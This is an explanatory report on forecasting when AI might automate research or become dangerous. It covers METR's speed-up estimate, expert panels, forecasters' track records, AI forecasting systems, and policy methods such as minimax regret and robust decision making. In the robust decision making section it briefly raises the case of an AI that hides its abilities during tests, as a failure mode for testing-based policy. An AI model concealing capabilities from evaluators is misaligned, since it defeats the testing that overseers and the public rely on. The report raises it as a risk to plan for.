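Forecasts based on how much AI speeds up work depend heavily on the speedup they start from. In the August version of the forecast for automated programming, Kokotajlo assumed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that AI could replace programmers once it made them 20 times as fast. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19 times the speed without AI, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If AI made programmers only 1.2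 times as fast in August, the top of the range in a February METR study, the date would be a year later. METR thought that study underestimated the speedup, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it.

The earliest date, from the filtered simulations, deserves the least confidence. Before METR's assessment, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate treats that estimate as exact, but METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3. When a noisy measurement contradicts a firm expectation, the best estimate usually lies between the two. Suppose the speed-up from AI is either 1.7 or 1.3, and the prior chance of 1.7 is 4 percent. If METR's evidence is five times as likely with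 a speed-up of 1.7 as with one of 1.3, the chance of 1.7 rises to only 17 percent. If it is 20 times as likely, the chance rises to 45 percent. The model's original probability may have been too low, and Lifland and colleagues are trying to find out why the model failed. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the simulations gave later dates.

Most of the six methods give 2027, but they are not fully independent. Several use data from Anthropic, and two can use the same self-reports of productivity. Davidson's model assumes strong feedback, which is disputed. The straight-line methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which could make their dates too late. But they also assume that AI's research judgement will keep improving at the recent pace. OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgement, and METR's November tests found models weak at it. In February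 2026, before METR's assessment, Kwa published a simpler model with eight parameters, which gave a date of about 2032 for 99 percent automation of AI research.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals. A company that starts the year five months behind the frontier and ends it level has made 17 months of frontier progress in 12 months, about 1.4 times the frontier's pace, even if the frontier hasn't sped up. The public capability index fits this explanation fairly well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the record in June 2024, OpenAI and Google set several records after that, and a Claude model led again in June 2026. If Anthropic fell behind during the earlier period, its progress then was unusually slow, and using that period as the baseline exaggerates the later change. METR acknowledges that the earlier rate may have been unusually low.

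The estimate of 1.4 for all developers supports the same conclusion. If AI accounts for 80 percent of that smaller speed-up, its contribution is about 1.3. Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, according to thezvi. METR gives two other possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks.

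Greater inputs could also explain part of the speed-up. Anthropic's revenue paid for more researchers, experiments and custom training tasks, and METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. METR saw data on headcount, but readers can't use the published version to separate the effect of extra staff from that of AI. A speed-up from extra spending lasts only as long as spending keeps growing at the higher rate, while one from AI assistance would survive a funding shortage.

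Finally, AI may have sped up research once without starting a loop. If it has taken over most of the coding and little else, further gains in coding speed will speed up research less and less, as in the 60 percent example. Progress would then follow a steeper straight line until AI could do the remaining work. The index may also overstate the gain, because its tasks are easy for a computer to check. METR found in March 2026 that maintainers of open-source software would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

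Results from public models are only weak evidence of a large speed-up across the industry. The record on the capability index rose from 153.1 in November 2025 to 167 in September 2026, a rate of about 17 points a year, compared with a trend of 14. If the whole frontier moved at 1.9 times the trend in 2027, the index would gain about 27 points that year and finish close to the 198 in the official's fast case. That case is a serious enough possibility to prepare for, but the published evidence is too weak to make it her central forecast.

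### Pauses and slowdowns

Developers can also choose to slow down. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, with OpenAI stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

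A two-week pause at one company barely changes a forecast for 2028. If every frontier developer stopped for six months in 2027, the capability index would reach about 177 at the start of 2028 instead of 184. A pause by the leading developer alone can delay the frontier only until a rival reaches the same level, which would probably take four or five months, judging by past gaps between the best models. If companies stopped releasing models but continued to train them, public scores would level off while the companies' internal systems kept improving, and an official who watched only the public scores would think the danger had receded.

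Lifland and colleagues attach a condition to their forecast for 2027, that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August they had assumed that developers would go as fast as technically possible. A regulator who wants to know what will actually happen also needs the probability of a slowdown. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 is 60 percent without a slowdown and 10 percent with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30 percent. The overall chance is then

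0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

If a slowdown became as likely as not, the overall chance would fall to 35 percent without any new evidence about the technology.

Forecasts can also change the outcome they predict. Lifland and colleagues published theirs quickly because they want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If governments agreed to a pause and no superhuman AI researcher appeared in 2027, that would not prove the forecast wrong, because it was conditional on there being no pause. The official's rule could have the same effect on a smaller scale if it made developers wait for safeguards before training their next models. She should therefore ask forecasters for one probability with her rule in force and another without it.

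## Expert forecasts and how accurate they have been

Before relying on forecasters' probabilities, an official needs to know how researchers collect them and how accurate similar forecasts have been. In a survey, researchers question a large group once. With a standing panel, they question the same people every month or so, which shows how their views change. On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability and revise it as news comes in. A scenario such as AI 2027 describes a sequence of dated events, which readers can later compare with what happened.

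### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Good calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. In a city where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use the forecast to decide when to take an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards a forecaster for telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

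B = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

A survey by the website AI Digest, which Epoch AI reviewed a year later, provides a real example. It asked 421 people how likely OpenAI was to raise its own risk ratings for its models during 2025. The median answer was 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the score is

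(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 = 0.26

The respondents' score on the three questions was slightly worse than if they had answered 50 percent every time. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same three probabilities should expect a score of about 0.23, so three questions are far too few to show that the respondents were badly calibrated. Most of the error came from the question about weapons, because many respondents doubted that models could give novices meaningful help. That mistake is worrying for officials concerned about catastrophic risks.

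Nobody can yet calculate a Brier score for a forecast of AGI in 2050, so the only way to check the people who make such forecasts is to score their answers to questions about the next year or two.

### The panel's 40 percent

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065.

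The experts' median date of 2050 applies only if AGI comes this century, which they give an 80 percent chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. By the same calculation, it is 20 percent by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065, and it passes 50 percent in about 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Superforecasters reach 40 percent slightly earlier, in 2047.

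A 20 percent chance by 2039 is high enough to justify preparing, but the median date alone doesn't show that chance or how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on the panel's earlier forecasts, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. An official who consulted only one expert would therefore miss about half of the variation.

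The panel's answers also depend on the question. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. That is hard to reconcile with a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039. The panel's definition of AGI may explain part of the difference, because it requires AI that is on sale and covers every mainly non-physical occupation. A few very high answers can also raise an average well above the median. One reader of the announcement thinks it misreported the result.

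### Researchers, platforms and company leaders

The latest survey of AI researchers, which gave dates of 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, reflects their views in December 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* did not announce the results until September 2026. Portfolio reports that the survey team invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues, and about 10 percent replied. Researchers at frontier companies, who know the most about unreleased models, are probably under-represented because those companies publish less than they used to.

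The same survey asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the average was 18 percent. The answers show that concern is common among researchers, but there is no track record for judging how accurate such forecasts are.

A much smaller poll from October 2026 gave far earlier dates for AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, states that about 22 percent of the 103 researchers polled said AGI already exists, and another 24 percent expected it within two years. The poll used a looser definition than the panel's, requiring only that AI match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, so the results don't show that researchers now expect AGI decades earlier than they did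 before. More than half of the respondents also thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough.

Metaculus has a mixed record on AI. A review of one of its earlier tournaments for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The tournament offered prize money, so carelessness probably doesn't explain these errors. Earlier analyses had found that forecasts on AI questions were better than chance but worse than the site's average.

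Company leaders tend to give the earliest dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei's prediction, from January 2025, that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk predicted a system more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. That date has passed and few people would say he was right, though his wording is vague enough to dispute. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexander Wang, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", a claim that nobody can score because it has no date or test.

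Other people revised their forecasts in November after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of that somewhat below 50 percent and thinks many people were only catching up with evidence they should have used months ago. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, who sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months AI could kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government, a view the article describes as an outlier even among people who worry about such risks. Most of these revisions respond to the same report, and the people making them belong to a small circle, so together they amount to roughly one new piece of evidence.

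### Forecasts for 2025

Epoch AI's review compared the AI Digest survey's median forecasts with what had happened by the end of 2025. The respondents were mostly junior AI professionals and enthusiasts. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Question | Figure in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
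| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, original set | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

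The median forecast was nearly exact on two of the five benchmarks and too high on one, SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI was puzzled by the overestimate and doubted that faulty questions explained it. But OpenAI later audited the benchmark and found serious flaws in about 80 of its 500 problems, so faulty questions may explain some of the overestimate.

The largest error in percentage points was on Cybench, the benchmark closest to the official's concern, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* attributes part of the error to the survey, which told respondents that the best score was 35 percent when a US government institute had already measured 45 percent for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast of about 62 percent was a gain of 1.1 in log-odds over 35 percent. The same gain from 45 percent gives 71 percent, so the outdated figure can account for about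 nine of the 20 points.

The reasons respondents gave help explain the rest. Some based their forecasts on how hard the exercises looked instead of extending the trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny.

The revenue question also started from an outdated figure, and the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Respondents who extended past growth typically assumed that revenue would double or triple. Even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far below the result, so most of this error came from underestimating growth.

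### Todd's comparison

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted within six months took six to 18 months.

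The table gives his main examples, with the panel's exact medians for the time horizon. Todd is himself a member of the panel.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most panelists) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
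| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | None (most forecasters) | None |

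The ranking of the groups is less certain than the overall direction. Superforecasters expected a model to reach an 80 percent time horizon of eight hours in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2037.

The experts' answers imply that the horizon's growth will suddenly slow. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, so it would have to double about every seven months to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. It would then double only about every two and a half years to reach eight hours in 2030. Even if it doubled every 196 days, METR's slower long-run rate, it would go from 3.4 to eight hours by about August 2027. Panelists may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions separately.

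Scoring forecasts before their deadline also biases the tally towards those that were too low. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year had already proved too low if the result had passed it, but none could yet be proved too high, so a fair tally has to wait for the remaining results. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

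AI 2027, published in April 2025, is the most prominent scenario that people have graded. The team that wrote it judged in early 2026 that measurable quantities were moving at about 65 percent of the pace it predicted. About half of the graded predictions concerned computing power, and counting every prediction equally raised the average to 75 percent. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated 70 to 90 percent. If that pace held, an event that the scenario places in December 2027 would happen between March 2028 and January 2029. Revenue, however, grew faster than the scenario predicted. According to Todd, it put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

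Forecasts of AI's effects on the whole economy have not been too low so far. High AI revenue is consistent with this, because even $100 billion is only about a third of one percent of US output, too little to show in national statistics. An official could reasonably assume that published forecasts of AI test scores are too low, but she has no evidence that forecasts of unemployment are. Forecasters also overestimated public concern, so she can't count on public pressure to get her rule adopted.

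### A famous problem in mathematics

The worst forecasts were about mathematics. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem was about 2054. He means a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which a foundation offered a million dollars each. The panel's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7 percent chance by December 2027.

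In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd says the result seems right but could take several years to validate fully. If it is correct, his forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1, and the researchers' median was 28 years too late. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted such progress. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

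The 2054 date is also hard to reconcile with respondents' forecast that machines would do every task better than people by 2042. Both could be right, since a Millennium problem is one that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, and a machine better than all of them might need another 12 years. Still, the gap suggests that respondents used the problem's difficulty for people as a guide to how long AI would take.

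### Why the forecasts were too slow

Todd traces many of his early errors to how he handled the faster progress since 2024. In early 2025, it was unclear whether that progress would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. On the capability index, the old trend was about 8 points a year and the new one about 15. Someone who assumed 11.5 would be about 5 points too low after 18 months at the faster rate, enough to make the forecast time horizon only half as long as it should be.

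That hedge was sensible given less than a year of data on the new trend, but it turned out to be wrong. The same forecasters won't necessarily repeat the mistake. Todd says he had corrected it by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved.

He had also extrapolated percentage scores in a straight line instead of converting them to log-odds first. Straight-line forecasts are too low when scores are low, which is when people usually forecast, and too high when scores are near the maximum.

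Many forecasters also assumed that scores on a hard test would rise slowly, as the respondents did with Cybench. A test's difficulty determines how long scores stay near zero. Once scores start to rise, their speed depends on how fast models are improving, so scores on a very hard test can go from 5 to 90 percent as quickly as on an easy one. Todd made a related mistake in mathematics, where he expected a large gap between solving problems with known answers and finding something new.

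Forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the dates that researchers in the 2016 survey had given for 32 milestones, and judged them "just right" on the broadest summary. The recent underestimates come from a period when the trend became steeper, so they may not continue.

### Whether AGI dates should move too

Experts underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, but this is only weak evidence that AGI will also come sooner than they expect. The survey of AI researchers gives some support, since its date for machines that can do every task moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. Forecasters who use all the available evidence should revise their dates later about as often as earlier, so repeated moves in one direction may mean the dates are still too late. But three revisions in the same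 direction would happen by chance one time in four, and each round had different respondents. The AI Futures Project has revised in both directions, moving its dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026.

The AI Digest survey is a more direct test of whether accurate benchmark forecasts support short timelines. If they did, people with short timelines should have scored better, but the AI Futures Project reports that those who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI adds that the group expecting it later did slightly better, by a margin that could be chance. People can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades and differs from Lifland mainly on how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards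 it.

The panel's median date of 2050 was 24 years away, and how far to move it depends on the kind of error. If the experts have the general pace right but their dates are about three years late, as their eight-hour forecast suggests for software, the median becomes 2047. If progress is instead twice as fast as they expect, it becomes 2038. Recent results support the faster pace for work that a computer can check, but there is little evidence of it for learning on the job or other lagging abilities.

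Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar objection to the November revisions in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. People who forecast late dates often grant that AI may soon automate AI research, but they expect progress in other areas to wait for data from outside AI research. METR's assessment contains no evidence on whether that wait is necessary, so it shouldn't change their minds. The mathematical results are harder for some of them to dismiss, because those results count against the view that AI can't produce original ideas.

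The official should therefore use the faster trend for hacking exercises and move the panel's AGI dates some years earlier, giving more weight to the early dates. Most panelists answered before METR published its result for Mythos, and all of them answered before the summer's mathematics results. Their estimate of a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 is probably too low, but the track record doesn't justify near-certainty by 2028.

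### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions with clear answers and deadlines. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test in July. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete. He works with the forecasting company Preseen, so he has an interest in the result, but public competitions have had similar results. In early September, two AI systems took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

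Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that ForecastBench shows parity. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* explains that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while AI systems can enter many times. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that many questions concern data series such as interest rates and share prices, which suit machines better than politics does. These criticisms are fair, but they don't explain the results of the Metaculus Cup, where people and machines answered the same new questions.

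Forecasting scientific progress is a separate skill from scientific reasoning, and AI models do badly at it. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built questions from 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026. GPT-5.4 picked the method behind an advance from four options 79 percent of the time. It was right 49 percent of the time when asked whether a particular advance would happen by a certain date, while always answering "no" would have been right 57 percent of the time.

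All six models also predicted that advances would come later than they did, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months on average. The models seem to underestimate progress, as people tend to, but the method exaggerates this because Wu and colleagues asked for dates only for advances that had already happened by March 2026. Even a good forecaster's predictions would look too late on such a list, because it leaves out every advance that took longer than expected. Wu and colleagues also tested general-purpose models rather than the specialised systems that win forecasting competitions.

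The main attraction of AI forecasting systems for the official is their lower cost. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. With an AI system, she could update a hundred forecasts of benchmark scores every morning. But she also wants to know how likely a serious attack is with and without her rule. About a year before that article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions of this kind and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters but expected gradual improvement.

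Even an accurate conditional forecast could mislead a regulator. Governments often pass strict rules after a disaster, when the danger is already high, so a forecaster could correctly give a higher chance of attacks in futures where a rule exists, even though the rule prevents some of them. The regulator needs to know what the rule would change if everything else stayed the same, and a good score on ForecastBench is little evidence that a system can estimate that.

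## Choosing a policy when the probabilities are disputed

The official can adjust forecasts for the forecasters' track records, but she will still be unable to reconcile some of them when she has to decide. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives AGI a 20 percent chance by 2039. The several methods for choosing a policy in this situation differ mainly in how much they rely on probabilities.

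### Risk and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty. A fire insurer deals with risk. It doesn't know which houses will burn down next year, but it can set a premium using records of many similar houses. Uncertainty applies to situations so unusual that there is no group of similar cases to count. The arrival of AI that can carry out a catastrophic attack is uncertain in this sense, because we have no records of earlier civilisations that built AI.

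Some economists reject the distinction. SUERF's *Radical Uncertainty* recounts how Milton Friedman and the statistician L. J. Savage argued that anyone who chooses rationally must act on subjective probabilities, even without records to base them on. This is a strong argument about one person's choices, but it doesn't give a shared probability to a committee whose members disagree.

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term policy, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the main forces interact, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them. All three are in dispute for AI. Forecasters disagree about whether high benchmark scores lead to automated research, they give dates decades apart, and people weigh a chance of disaster against better medicine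 differently.

### A table of losses

The table below compares three policies the official could adopt. All the numbers are invented. They show total losses, in arbitrary points, from both the harm AI does and the benefits lost because of rules. "Early" means AI becomes able to carry out a catastrophic attack by 2028, "middle" means around 2031, and "late" means after 2035.

| Policy | Early | Middle | Late |
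|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Prepare and set triggers | 45 | 15 | 8 |
| Wait | 100 | 40 | 0 |

A disaster causes a loss of 100, so each expected loss is 100 times the chance of a disaster, plus whatever the policy itself adds. Strict rules add 20 in every case, preparing adds 8, and waiting adds nothing. In the early case, the chance of a disaster is 10 percent under strict rules, 37 percent with preparation and 100 percent with waiting. In the middle case, the chances are 5, 7 and 40 percent. In the late case, the chance is zero under all three policies, because defenders have had time to get ready.

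### Expected value

The standard method multiplies each loss by the probability of its case, adds up the results for each policy, and chooses the policy with the lowest total. If early arrival has probability p, and the middle and late cases are equally likely, the expected losses are:

- Strict rules: 22.5 + 7.5p
- Prepare: 11.5 + 33.5p
- Wait: 20 + 80p

Strict rules are best if the chance of early arrival is above about 42 percent. Below that, preparing is best. If everyone agrees to exclude the middle case, however, waiting is better than preparing, but only when the chance of early arrival is below about 13 percent.

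Comparing the expected values of policies can narrow a dispute considerably. A colleague who puts early arrival at 5 percent and another who puts it at 40 percent should both choose to prepare, provided they also accept that the middle and late cases are equally likely. The official then doesn't have to decide who is right. But if one colleague says 20 percent and another says 60, they should choose different policies.

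Lempert and colleagues doubt that consulting more experts would resolve such a disagreement. Experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised, and each side has reason to choose probabilities that support the policy it already wants. A policy that is optimal under one set of assumptions may also do very badly if those assumptions are wrong.

### Minimax regret

Savage's minimax regret rule needs no probabilities. A policy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss any available policy would have in that future. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest.

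| Policy | Regret if early | Regret if middle | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Prepare and set triggers | 15 | 0 | 8 | 15 |
| Wait | 70 | 25 | 0 | 70 |

Minimax regret therefore favours preparing. Max-min, a more pessimistic method, compares policies only by their worst outcomes, so it favours strict rules, whose worst loss, 30, is the smallest. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of economic models of climate change, describes max-min as often too conservative. Max-min ignores the losses a policy causes in futures where nothing goes wrong.

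One weakness of minimax regret is that its choice between two policies can depend on a third that nobody would adopt, so anyone who helps write the list of options can influence the result. Suppose someone adds a total ban on advanced AI, with losses of 20, 60 and 80. The ban's largest regret is 80, too high for it to be selected. But it lowers the smallest possible loss in the early case from 30 to 20, which raises the largest regret of preparing to 25. The largest regret of strict rules stays at 20, so minimax regret now selects strict rules instead of preparing.

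Lempert and colleagues also criticize the method because it gives an opinion the same weight whether one person or a thousand hold it, and because it can be too sensitive to very unlikely disasters.

Researchers can combine the two methods by using probabilities only where there is some basis for them. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does this for climate policy. The researchers built 100 model structures from the published literature and found the best policy within each, averaging over uncertain parameters. They then tested every policy in all 100 structures and picked the one with the smallest maximum regret. As the title indicates, allowing that a model might be wrong favoured faster cuts in emissions. The official could similarly treat the AI Futures Project's model and a slower one as separate structures, without deciding how likely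 each is to be right.

### Which losses matter most

The largest number in the official's table is the loss of 100 from waiting in the early case, but changing it alone would not affect the choice under minimax regret. Even if it were 30, waiting would still have a regret of 25 in the middle case, and preparing would still be the choice.

The loss of 45 from preparing in the early case matters much more. If it were above 50, the largest regret of preparing would exceed 20, and strict rules would be the better choice. They would also be better if the loss from them in the late case were below 15 instead of 20. The official should therefore spend her time estimating how well preparations would work if AI became dangerous sooner than expected, and how much would be lost if strict rules turned out to be unnecessary.

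The loss from a disaster also matters because it affects several entries in the table at once. The next table shows each policy's largest regret as that loss changes and everything else stays the same.

| Loss from a disaster | Strict rules now | Prepare and set triggers | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 8 | 25 |
| 100 | 20 | 15 | 70 |
| 200 | 20 | 42 | 160 |

Strict rules are the best choice once the loss from a disaster exceeds about 119. A larger loss also favors strict rules under expected value. If the loss is 200, they are best when the chance of early arrival is above about 19 percent, down from 42 percent. People who agree on every date may therefore still disagree about policy because some are thinking of a week-long power cut and others of the end of humanity.

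### Robust decision making

A table with three futures leaves out most of what could happen. Robust decision making, a five-step method developed by Lempert and colleagues, uses computers to test policies against hundreds or even millions of possible futures. The aim is to find a policy that does reasonably well in most of them, compared with the alternatives.

1. The people involved list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control, the ways they would judge success, and the possible relationships among these.
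2. A computer program generates a large and varied set of futures from the list.
3. Analysts look for a policy with low regret across many futures and according to different people's values.
4. The computer searches for futures in which that policy does badly.
5. The analysts change the policy to deal with those futures and repeat the search. At the end, they report where the policy still fails.

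The official's plan to prepare does badly when AI becomes dangerous early and a disaster is very costly. Suppose she adds emergency powers to suspend access to a dangerous system within days. This raises the cost of the policy from 8 to 11 but cuts the chance of a disaster in the early case from 37 to 20 percent. If a disaster costs 200, the largest regret of her plan falls from 42 to 11, compared with 20 for strict rules. Another search shows that the new plan does worse than strict rules if a disaster costs more than about 290.

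Robust policies are usually adaptive, meaning they change as new information comes in. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) explains that RDM uses computation to improve decisions rather than predictions. It can therefore be useful even if no one predicts the date of AGI correctly.

The main danger is that the set of futures isn't varied enough. If no simulated future includes an AI that hides its abilities during tests, the simulations won't show that a policy based on testing can fail in that way. Lempert and colleagues acknowledged that there were no widely accepted standards for judging the programs that generate futures. They preferred to include some futures that might be impossible rather than leave out one that could matter. People still have to decide which of the remaining failures they can accept.

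Water planners have used robust decision making. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends it for frontier AI, arguing that policies that ignore deep uncertainty tend to end in overconfidence, or in gridlock because people can't agree on the assumptions. The forum post *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* notes many probabilistic forecasts of AI but no computer modelling of this exploratory kind. The method is promising for the official's problem, but she would be among the first to try it in AI policy.

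### Keeping options open while buying information

The official can also postpone the hardest part of her decision and pay to learn more first. Businesses often do this, for example by selling a new product in one city before building a factory. She would choose a cheap action that doesn't rule out the others, decide what evidence would change her choice, and pay for that evidence only if it is worth more than it costs.

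Suppose the chance of early arrival is 40 percent and the middle and late cases have a 30 percent chance each. Preparing is then the best policy, with an expected loss of 24.9. Now suppose a testing programme could tell the official in time whether AI will become dangerous early. She would impose strict rules if the answer was yes and prepare if it was no. Her expected loss would be

0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 11.5 = 18.9

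The programme is therefore worth up to 6 points. If it gives the right answer only 80 percent of the time, it is worth about 3.5. Information is worth less when the decision is clearer. With a 10 percent chance of early arrival, even a perfect answer is worth only 1.5 points, because the official would probably prepare anyway.

This approach fails if the answer comes too late. If the official needs two years to pass strict rules, six months' warning is of little use to her. She would have to draft the rules and obtain the legal powers beforehand, which is why the policy in the table combines preparing with triggers. Waiting can also close off options. If a company publishes a dangerous model's weights while the government is still studying the problem, the government can no longer control access to that model.

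### The UK government's five scenarios

Many governments lack the staff for computer modelling and use scenarios, as the OECD did in its four descriptions of AI in 2030. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a set that officials in any department can use to test their policies. It is built on six "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a lot for the future of AI and are hard to predict:

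- **Capability:** how fast AI improves, and in which areas it matches or exceeds people.
- **Distribution and model access:** how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and who can use their systems.
- **Security:** whether AI stays under control and how much malicious users can do with it.
- **Adoption:** how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it.
- **Labour displacement:** whether AI mainly helps workers or replaces them.
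- **Global cooperation:** whether countries agree on standards or compete at the expense of safety.

For the first edition, begun in 2023, the office used five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the implausible ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. In 2026 the office made labour displacement a separate uncertainty and rewrote all the scenarios. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty.

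| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
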